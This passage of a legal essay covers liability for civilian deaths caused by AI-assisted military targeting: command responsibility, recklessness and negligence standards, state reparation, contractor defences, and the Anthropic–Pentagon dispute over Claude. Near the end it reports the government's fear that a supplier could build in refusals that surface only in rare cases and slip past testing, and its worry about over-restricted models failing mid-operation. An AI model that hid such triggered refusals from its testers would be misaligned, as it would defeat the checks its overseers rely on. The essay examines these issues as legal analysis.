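If the operator knew that she was attacking a taxi office, and her colonel had ignored reports that reviewers were approving strikes on places they knew to be civilian, a court could convict him because he should have known about the crime. The operator might instead have had no reason to doubt the output, while the colonel ignored a week of reports that the software kept mistaking taxi offices for drone posts. He would be just as careless and the same six people would be dead, but Article 28 would not apply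 because no subordinate had committed a crime. The lower standard of fault for commanders is therefore unavailable when software has misled everyone below them. Reports of machine errors are also notice of accidents, while Article 28 requires that the commander knew or should have known about crimes.

A commander can still be directly liable. If the colonel knew that the place was a taxi office and hid the transcripts from the operator, he committed the crime through her, and the Rome Statute allows his conviction even though she is innocent. A commander can also be guilty of ordering a crime. In the Blaškić case, the appeal judges held that it was enough to give an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit a crime in carrying it out.

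Coco's example of a general shows how hard direct liability can be to prove. Under pressure for results, the general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has previously mistaken civilians for combatants. It destroys a school, which the general did not want. But some lawyers argue that a person knows that harm will occur "in the ordinary course of events" if they use a system in an environment it wasn't trained in and where it predictably fails.

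A prosecutor could support that argument with numbers. Suppose a general approves 100 strikes from a list on which one target in ten is a civilian. If the errors are independent, the chance that no strike targets a civilian is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. At least one strike is practically certain to target a civilian, though the general does not know which. The defence would reply that the general aimed every strike at a supposed combatant, and that any long bombing campaign is certain to kill some civilians, which does not make it a crime. No court seems to have decided this question for AI. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if an easy check could have removed most of the civilians from the list.

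A long failure to act can also be evidence of direct guilt. Galić had ordered his troops in writing to respect the Geneva Conventions, and nobody produced an order to attack civilians. The majority still inferred that he had ordered the attacks, partly because he knew of the crimes and failed to stop them for about 23 months. Judge Rafael Nieto-Navia objected that an omission cannot be an order and would have convicted him under command responsibility instead. A commander who left a faulty targeting system running for two years might face a similar but weaker inference, because Galić's soldiers were choosing to shoot civilians.

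### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt command responsibility by treating decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to have the system designed, tested and updated so that it complies with the law. The duty to prevent crimes would require monitoring the system and having a way to override or stop it. The people responsible would face discipline. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders if they controlled part of how the system worked.

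These are sensible duties, and the proposal would reach the colonel who ignored the reports about taxi offices. But it does not solve the problem of the missing crime, because software can't have a guilty mind, however lawyers classify it. The proposal also stretches the idea of control, since a programmer who left the supplier two years before a strike cannot prevent it or punish anyone. Criminal courts are supposed to read offences strictly, so that people can know in advance what is forbidden, and a judge might reasonably say that treating a procurement officer as a commander would require a treaty change. Scharf and Bazzy describe the standard as negligence, which fits the wording of Article 28 but not the Blaškić judgment.

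Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly rely on it as accessories. They base this on the Katanga case. Katanga supplied weapons for a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro, and in 2014 the ICC convicted him as an accessory, not as a principal. They see a parallel with people who set up a risky targeting system without choosing any particular victim.

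The parallel is weak. The rule used against Katanga covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and Katanga knew what the fighters meant to do to the villagers. Software has no purpose, and the officers who use it may all want to hit only combatants. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend liability to people who "should have known" that their contribution helped to bypass legal safeguards, which goes further than the rule. They argue that this would stop developers and officers from protecting themselves by staying ignorant. It probably would, but the Katanga case also confirmed the strict reading of Article 30, so the case is an unlikely basis for punishing negligence.

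### Recklessness, negligence or strict liability

The most modest reform would be to accept recklessness as sufficient everywhere. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), an earlier article by Bo, examines whether risk-taking could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians when AI supports the decision. Under this reform, a court would convict the operator in the taxi example who suspected the truth and approved the strike anyway, and few people would find that unfair.

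But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and automation bias makes people less aware of it. An operator who trusts the machine completely will not suspect that it is wrong. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises Bo's article, accepts that most cases of humans working with such systems would not meet even the lower standards. The reform might be more effective against senior officers, who see the error reports and test results and have time to think about them.

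Taking a known risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. Anyone who knows that a system is sometimes wrong takes a known risk with every approval. If that alone were reckless, no commander could use any source of intelligence, human or artificial. To decide whether the risk was unjustified, a court would need to ask how large it was, what the strike was meant to achieve and which checks were available.

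A negligence standard would also make the operator who never opened the transcripts criminally liable. It would give reviewers a strong reason to read them, and military law already punishes some careless conduct. However, calling such negligence a war crime would put a distracted lieutenant in the same category as a sniper who shoots children. It could also make the last operator a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Under a fair negligence rule, courts would have to consider who had the power to change the process as well as who pressed the button.

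Strict liability would remove the need to prove a guilty mind for at least part of the crime. Scharf and Bazzy discuss two versions, one by Mia Swart and one by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake. Williams and Westlake draw on "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine that the ICTY used to convict members of a group for crimes beyond their common plan. They argue that taking part in a collective system such as AI-assisted military infrastructure should be enough for criminal liability, whatever the individual intended.

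Scharf and Bazzy reply that even the widest form of this doctrine required the further crimes to be foreseeable, so it still required fault. The UN-backed court in Cambodia refused to apply that form, and the ICC has not used it. Strict liability would also need a new treaty and changes to the Rome Statute, when states are reluctant to accept new limits on their armed forces. Some experts fear that reopening the existing treaties could weaken them.

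Bo's 2025 article, which does not offer a single new standard, answers Kevin Jon Heller's 2023 argument that the law already excuses soldiers who make honest mistakes, such as taking a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller considers the responsibility gap from autonomous weapons worrying only if it is larger than the gap with human soldiers, and expects machines to misidentify fewer targets. Bo replies that armies rarely publish human error rates for comparison, and that human and machine errors cannot be cleanly separated. Some are "forced errors", which a person makes because of earlier faults in the system, as when a lieutenant gives approval after an update has removed the dates from her screen.

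Bo expects prosecutors to focus less on the person who launches an attack and more on people who failed to supervise the system, and to rely more on knowledge of risks than on direct intent. This would suit AI-supported targeting better than looking for an operator who wanted to kill civilians. Heller still has a point that an honest mistake is not morally worse because a computer contributed to it. The better reason for stricter rules is that one careless decision about a system can lead to hundreds of wrong strikes, so the people who make such decisions should have to check more carefully than a soldier identifying one vehicle.

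Even a recklessness rule for senior officers would not give the taxi drivers' families a conviction if everyone had taken proper care. Strict liability would, but only by punishing an operator who did nothing wrong. A state can compensate the families without sending anyone to prison.

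## Responsibility of states and compensation for victims

A state can be responsible for a strike even if a court acquits everyone who took part in it. One reason is that the Rome Statute leaves out a common kind of breach, the failure to take precautions. Rona (2026), who helped to draft the detailed definitions of the ICC's crimes, explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters deliberately omitted such failures because they thought the standards too vague for criminal punishment. A state still has to answer to other states for them.

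### From conduct to reparation

The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Lawyers widely regard its articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Article 2 sets two conditions for responsibility: the conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations.

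Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's rank or function. The armed forces are state organs, so the rule covers the commander, the analyst who listed the target and the office that bought the software. Article 7 extends it to soldiers who exceed their authority or disobey orders. A state that knowingly aids another state's breach can also be responsible.

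Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its act, or its failure to act, does not conform to what the obligation requires. The International Law Commission's commentary cites the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. A state whose army ignores reports that its software mistakes taxi offices for drone posts is in a similar position. National law is no defence, so a Pentagon waiver of its own testing rules would not excuse a breach that followed.

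Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury, both material and moral, which can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation as far as possible. Compensation covers financial losses, including lost profits. Satisfaction addresses what money cannot repair, for example through an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. Article 30 also requires the state to stop the wrongful act and, if circumstances require, to guarantee that it will not happen again. After a software error, such a guarantee might mean withdrawing the model until the army has retested it. Hathaway wants states to make this kind of correction.

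### Why software does not break the link

Some lawyers doubt that these rules work when a machine acts by itself. Bérénice Boutin argues that if nobody can intervene once a weapon is active, its link to human conduct is too weak for ordinary attribution. Boutin would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction or control, the test in Article 8. Boutin sees no such problem with decision-support systems, because the officials who choose to use them are a sufficient link to the state.

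Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that a state can act only through people, so the law treats what they do in carrying out its functions as the state's own conduct. Attribution therefore does not depend on cause and effect. A crew that activates a weapon is carrying out a state function, whatever the software does next. Gaeta adds that if choosing to use a decision-support system is a sufficient link for attribution, choosing to use an autonomous weapon should be too.

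Article 8 could even make attribution harder. Malik and colleagues explain that it deals with groups outside the state and brings in a strict test from the ICJ's Nicaragua case, under which financing and equipping a group and selecting its targets were not enough for attribution.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same result as Gaeta, but through the commander, who is an organ of the state and must authorise the weapon's use lawfully. Pacholska worries that a blameless commander could face charges so that the state can be held responsible, and therefore suggests treating future weapons that rewrite their own rules as agents of the state. This is unnecessary for Maven or Lavender, because a soldier approves the target.

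### Is an honest mistake a breach?

Breach is harder to establish than attribution, because many duties in war require only reasonable care. Under the commission's commentary, whether a breach requires fault depends on the obligation. An army that took all feasible precautions has not breached the duty to take them, even if civilians died. The dispute is over whether an army breaks the separate rule against directing attacks at civilians when it attacks people it reasonably took for fighters.

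Pacholska imagines a base with an automatic gun system that flags people who carry weapons, come close and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base carrying machetes for protection. The system flags them, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander orders the guns to fire. Pacholska concludes that if no further check was feasible, the state broke no rule and bears no responsibility, because "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake removes.

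Some case law supports reading intent into the principle of distinction. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies ever to judge states for breaches of humanitarian law, found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It did not hold Eritrea responsible, because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle as a ban on "intentional attacks". Israel, New Zealand and the United States also read intent into the rule, though Pacholska calls the support for this reading modest.

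Gaeta argues, by contrast, that even a reasonable mistake does not affect whether a state has broken the ban on attacking civilians. Supporters of this reading note that Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be "wilful" to count as a grave breach, but does not mention a state of mind in the basic rule. It also seems fairer for the loss to fall on the army that made the mistake than on the family it bombed.

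In January 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic asked in posts on the blog EJIL:Talk! whether international law has consistent and fair rules for state agents who kill because of a mistake of fact, and how far anyone can generalise about them. Other lawyers cite his posts for different points. Gaeta lists them beside the view that the targeting rules tolerate reasonable mistakes. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a page by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), cites them for an "objectivist" approach, in which mistake is no excuse.

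The commission's list of general excuses does not include mistake, so a state that has broken a rule cannot plead mistake. But if a rule requires only a reasonable belief, a state that acted on such a belief has not broken it.

A state's responsibility also depends on which mistakes the law excuses. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), an article about the Ukrainian airliner, distinguishes a standard that excuses any honest mistake from one that also requires the mistake to be reasonable. Requiring only honesty would work badly for AI, because an army that had never tested its software could honestly believe every output.

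### What this means for a wrong AI output

The dispute matters only when an army has taken proper care, and often it has not. Rona doubts that the Minab school strike breached the principle of distinction if the attackers honestly thought the school was part of a naval compound, but thinks it almost certainly breached the duty to take precautions, which is enough to make the United States responsible. The downing of the Ukrainian airliner is similar. According to Just Security, an Iranian officer could not tell whether the aircraft was civilian, tried for less than a minute to reach his command centre, then fired two missiles, killing all 176 people on board. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) describes this as a likely violation of humanitarian law but not a war crime.

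In the taxi example, the operator who never opened the transcripts is probably not a war criminal, but her state failed to take a feasible precaution and owes reparation. The two sides disagree only about the last version, in which she read a faulty translation and an informant confirmed it. Under Pacholska's view the state owes nothing in that case, while under Gaeta's it owes the six families full reparation.

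When an AI system contributes to a mistake, the state's responsibility also depends on whose knowledge is attributed to the state. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target includes assessing the reliability of the system that helped to identify it. An operator can seldom do that without her army's help. The commission's commentary treats the state as a single entity. If the army's testers knew that the software confused taxi offices with drone posts, it would be odd to call the state's mistake reasonable because nobody had told the operator. No court seems to have decided this.

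A state might instead call the wrong output a malfunction. Article 23 excuses a breach caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control, but only if this made it materially impossible to comply. The excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. Gaeta doubts that states could easily meet these conditions after an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. An army that fields a model with a known error rate has surely assumed the risk of those errors.

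### Iran Air Flight 655

The best-known payment for a misread targeting display followed the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so he relied on his crew's reports. When the airliner did not answer radio warnings, he fired two missiles.

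The captain's mistake may have been reasonable given what he heard. It is harder to say that of the United States as a whole, because its own ship's consoles showed the correct altitude.

Iran first asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to condemn the attack. Unhappy with the response, it sued at the ICJ under two aviation treaties, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The United States raised preliminary objections in March 1991, and in August 1994 the two countries asked the court to postpone the hearings while they negotiated. They settled on 9 February 1996. Later that month, the court removed the case from its list after the two countries reported a "full and final settlement", according to the ICJ's notice *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*.

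A 1996 award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal shows that the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the Flight 655 case. The rest settled other disputes. The families of the 248 Iranians among the 290 dead were due $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The total is $61.8 million if 164 of the 248 were wage earners.

The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability. It had called its payments *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary, from the start. In 1988 the president offered them to the families "for humanitarian reasons", according to *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, an opinion by US government lawyers. The ICJ never ruled, so the case does not settle whether an honest mistake is a breach.

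### Why victims seldom reach a court

The families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had a government willing to sue. The International Law Commission's articles set out how states make claims against each other. They create no rights for individuals, though they do not exclude any that individuals may have. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A Somali family whose government depends on US military support can hardly expect that government to sue the United States.

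If the family sues in its own country's courts, the attacking state can usually claim immunity. The ICJ upheld this rule in 2012, when it found that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil claims over Nazi war crimes. The attacker's own courts may also reject the claim. US law bars claims that arise from the military's combat activities in wartime, and in 1992 an appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of Flight 655's victims for that reason.

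Secrecy is another barrier, as it is for people on watchlists. A family may know that a missile hit its house, but not that software had listed the address or that a reviewer had raised doubts.

Victims may therefore end up suing whoever a court can reach. In July 2023, Ukraine and other countries announced an ICJ case against Iran over the downing of the Ukrainian airliner (Bidnenko, *Ukraine dispatch*, 2023). A Canadian appeals court confirmed that the airline must pay the families full compensation because it had negligently misjudged the risk of flying from Tehran. A blog post in Ukrainska Pravda (2025) complained that the ruling shifts the main burden from the state that fired the missiles to the airline.

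### Condolence payments

Armed forces often give money to victims' families without accepting that they owe it. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Such condolence payments differ from reparation in most respects:

| | Reparation | Condolence payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for paying | A breach of international law | Sympathy, or a wish to keep good relations |
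| Is it a duty? | Yes | No |
| Amount | Enough to cover the full injury | Whatever the paying state decides |
| Other duties | Stopping the breach and, if needed, an apology and guarantees against repetition | None |
| Who receives it | Usually the victims' state, which may pass it on | Usually the family |

A condolence payment can reach a family within weeks, and nobody has to prove a breach. But a family that is refused one normally cannot appeal, and the army does not have to explain what went wrong or correct the software. Some states do not pay individuals at all. After the Hawija strike in Iraq, for example, the Netherlands funded community projects instead.

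Voluntary payments are weak evidence that states do not regard honest mistakes as breaches, although some scholars draw that inference. Pacholska observes that states pay for obvious violations in the same way. The amounts may reflect bargaining power more than harm. The average payment for an Iranian victim of Flight 655 was about $249,000, some 40 times the sum for a death at Kunduz. Iran had a case before the ICJ and other claims it could trade, while the Kunduz families had neither.

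### War torts

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for more of this harm. In 2016 Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. Civil law has long made those who carry out dangerous activities pay for accidents. Crootof proposed applying the same idea to states through "war torts", and later extended the proposal to lawful attacks that harm civilians. Claimants would have to show that the state's attack caused the harm, but not that anybody was at fault.

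The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not themselves require a state to compensate for harm from lawful conduct, but according to the commission's commentary, another rule may require it. States accepted such a rule for space objects in a 1972 treaty, which makes a state that launches an object liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up and received 3 million.

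One objection is that the proposal is unnecessary. West argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient, and Pacholska finds that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. These arguments are a good answer to the claim that using software prevents acts from being attributed to a state. But they don't help the last group of taxi drivers' families, who on Pacholska's own view have suffered a loss without a breach.

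States might also treat the payments as a price for killing civilians. Suppose a campaign has 13,500 strikes, one in 1,000 hits the wrong target, each wrong strike kills five people, and the state pays $250,000 for each death. The total is about $17 million, which is so little for a large air force that it would be a weak deterrent. If one strike in ten were wrong, the bill would be about $1.7 billion, and finance ministers would have reason to question the software. The scheme would still have to leave the state's duty to take precautions in place.

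A rule limited to AI would also be hard to apply, because families rarely learn whether AI was involved. They would have to prove its role before they could claim compensation, which would bring back much of the difficulty that strict liability is meant to remove. An army could also avoid paying by describing the error as human, which would be hard to disprove if human and AI errors are as entangled as Bo believes. Crootof's broader version avoids both problems because it covers civilian harm whatever the weapon. But it would cost far more, and states are less likely to accept it.

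Even under a no-fault scheme, the army could deny the facts, as the US military did with Barakat's claim over the Barisha strike. Such a scheme would have helped him only if someone outside the military could examine the evidence and decide who he was.

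## Responsibility of the companies that supply the systems

A family that cannot sue the state that bombed it may try to sue the companies whose software helped choose the target. These companies make many of the decisions that lead to errors, but US law protects them from most such claims, and they often cannot see how an army uses their software.

### What each side controls

| | Supplier | Armed force |
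|---|---|---|
| Data | Chooses and labels the training data | Feeds in live intelligence and keeps target records current |
| Threshold | Sets the default | Can usually raise or lower it |
| Interface | Decides what the screen shows and leaves out | Decides who uses it and how long each review may take |
| Updates | Writes them | Tests them and accepts or refuses them |
| Warnings | Tells the buyer about known limits | Tells operators and keeps within those limits |
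| Attack | No part in the decision | Chooses the region, the target and the weapon |

Responsibility can be harder to assign in real contracts, because an army may provide the training images itself and several companies may supply parts of the system. In Maven, Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Palantir's platform. If a model's output included a warning that an image was old, and the platform cut the warning to fit a small box, each company could say that its own part had worked.

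A supplier's control after delivery depends on where the software runs. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A monitoring tool gives each question a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use. A company that runs software on its own servers has much more control, because it can cut the customer off.

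### The government contractor defence

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. His father sued the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

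1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design is the government's job, and that suppliers would raise their prices if they were held liable for the government's choices.

AI suppliers may struggle to meet the first condition. A contract that requires software to find 90% of rocket launchers specifies a result rather than a design, and no official approves the millions of numerical weights that produce that result. The court also said that the defence would not cover a stock helicopter that the government ordered by model number, and an off-the-shelf language model seems similar.

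### Koohi and claims from combat

Suppliers have a second protection that does not depend on specifications. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States over the warship crew's alleged negligence, and sued the makers of the Aegis combat system over its design. The federal appeals court for the western states dismissed both claims.

Judge Reinhardt, who wrote the opinion, accepted that courts can hear claims for damages over military action, but held that the bar on claims from wartime combat also applies in undeclared wars. The makers had no immunity of their own, but the court ruled that federal law displaced the claims against them, because making them pay would create a duty of care in combat where Congress wanted none.

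The opinion gives three reasons for the combat exclusion. Congress did not want forces to be cautious when boldness might be needed. War harms countless innocent people, so compensating only the victims of negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while defending themselves.

These reasons apply better to the ship's crew than to the manufacturers. An engineer who designs a display years before a battle has time to be careful, and the threat of a lawsuit might improve the design without making sailors hesitate. The court never had to decide whether leaving altitude off the captain's large screens was a defect. Its statement that nobody owed the passengers reasonable care applies only to American damages law, not to the duty to take feasible precautions.

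Judges disagree about how far this protection extends. According to *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report, some lower courts have extended *Boyle* from goods to services, and some apply a broad "battlefield preemption" while others read the combat exclusion narrowly. In a petition to the Supreme Court over alleged torture, the Center for Constitutional Rights argued that judges had given contractors an immunity that Congress and the executive had chosen not to give them. The law firm Jenner & Block reports that, in the US government's view in a later case, courts agree that the claim must at least arise from the military's own combat activities. A claim over a wrong entry on a target list would normally meet that test, but a claim over a bad maintenance forecast that brought down an aircraft on a training flight at home would not.

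In the farmyard strike described earlier, the *Boyle* defence would probably fail. The contract did not mention the image dates that the supplier's update removed, so the army had not approved precise specifications for that part of the design. The families would still lose under *Koohi*, because the deaths arose from combat.

### State secrets and fraud on the buyer

A claim that survives both protections can still fail because the evidence is secret. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights on which the CIA took prisoners to be tortured. The judges decided that hearing the case would risk exposing state secrets, even though the government was not the original defendant. Plaintiffs suing over targeting software would need the model, the target file and the log, all of which are likely to be classified.

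The government that buys a system has stronger legal remedies against the supplier than the victims do. Under the US False Claims Act, passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union Army, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly lied to it, and employees who expose the fraud can receive a share. A supplier that invented its test results would risk this penalty, but none of the money would go to people harmed by the software.

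### A European comparison

The European Union's new product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The rules also cover faults introduced by updates.

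The EU's product liability rules contain no special defence for military contractors, though a company escapes liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. The rules are unlikely to help many victims of air strikes, because a court would often apply the law of the country where the harm happened, and secrecy laws can limit disclosure. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI before it reaches users, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

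### When supplying a system is a crime

The International Criminal Court can try a company's staff but not the company itself. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a supplier who only wants to make money can deny having that purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal required less. The help had to have a substantial effect on the crime, and the person giving it had to know that it would assist the crime. Some countries, including France and the Netherlands, can prosecute companies as well as individuals.

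Suppliers have been convicted when prosecutors could prove that they knew how their goods would be used. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, having found that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's Iraq the chemicals for mustard gas. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

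A supplier's knowledge is harder to prove when the product is targeting software. The same product can help to find a rocket launcher or a family, and the supplier may never learn which. A supplier can know that its system is wrong in one case out of ten without knowing that a customer means to attack civilians. Liability for assisting a crime also requires that a crime took place, and as with command responsibility, there may be none if every officer honestly believed the output.

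The evidence would be much stronger if an engineer working alongside the analysts heard them say they were using the software to find civilians to kill and reported it to headquarters, and the company kept sending updates. A company that arranged its contracts to keep such reports from reaching it would be no less blameworthy, though it would be harder to convict.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

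Contract terms give suppliers some control that the law does not. Microsoft's terms, for example, forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's communications intelligence agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In May, Microsoft had said that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

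Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

The withdrawal shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against a military customer in wartime. But Microsoft acted on journalists' findings, not on its own monitoring, and it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first story. A supplier that withdraws a service cannot make the customer delete the data it has collected or prevent it from finding another supplier.

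### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A larger dispute about usage terms began in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. According to the court order, the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It refused to allow the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

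Anthropic refused the first mostly for technical reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei also stressed that the company wanted to help defend the United States.

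The government held that elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), the acting attorney general said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also worried about whether it could rely on Anthropic. An official said that the company's leaders had suggested the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), a government lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

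The argument about democracy is serious, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses a company's executives. However, a state's right to decide which lawful operations to carry out does not oblige every company to sell it the tools. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law is unsettled, as it is for autonomous weapons. A refusal based on known faults works much like a safety warning, so an army that then uses a different model for the same task should at least check whether that model has the same faults.

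On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk" and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

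### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary order against the measures. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's purchasing agency restored civilian access to Claude in April, and that the government acknowledged that contractors could still use Claude commercially. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She struck down the designation under the first law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

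The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during an active war, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found no retaliation and took seriously the risk of over-restricted models failing in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

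The two rulings differ most on what a supplier could do to a model. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, and noted that the government had largely dropped its claim of a "backdoor". Katsas's concern about design can apply to the next model, which Anthropic could train to refuse certain tasks. Testing before use should find many such refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in rare circumstances. Any supplier's model carries that risk. Lin recorded that the government had conceded Claude was in itself no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only the question of whether to trust the company.

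The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings still stood at the start of December.

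### What Claude did within Maven

The phase-out allowed US Central Command to keep using Claude through Maven in the Iran war, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Washington Post reported in March 2026, citing people familiar with the system, that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Other reports say that older software and human analysts, not Claude, identified the targets, and that Claude helped officers search and summarise the intelligence.

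Both accounts could be partly right. If analysts had already entered 1,000 sites in a database and an officer asked which to strike first, Claude might "suggest" 200 without having found any of them. Its ranking would still matter, because the order of a list influences the people who review it. The officers' questions and Claude's full answers would show what Claude did, but the military has not published them and Anthropic cannot see them.

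On either account, Anthropic's terms seem to have allowed this use. Their limit on weapons covered only those that act without a person, so the dispute did not concern decision-support systems such as Maven.

### When neither side can see everything

A supplier should be responsible for defects it knew about or could have found, including a badly designed screen. Even if it cannot see what a customer asks the system, it can test the likely uses and warn about the results. An army that cannot inspect the model should still be responsible for error rates that reasonable testing would have revealed.

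Responsibility is hardest to assign for errors that appear only in live operations, where the army can see them and the supplier cannot. The army should have to report these errors, and the supplier should then have to correct the fault or advise against that use. Secrecy makes this awkward but not impossible, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. If an army buys a system without such an arrangement, it should bear most of the responsibility for repeated errors, but a supplier that agreed never to be told about them should bear some too.

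Suppliers also have to pass information to the military. Suppose a company's civilian customers discover that its newest model drops dates when it summarises documents, and an army is using the same model to summarise target files. If the company does not tell the army, it fails the warning condition in *Boyle* and loses that defence. The family of someone killed because of a missing date would still have to show that *Koohi* does not bar their claim.

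## Investigation after an error: the Minab school strike

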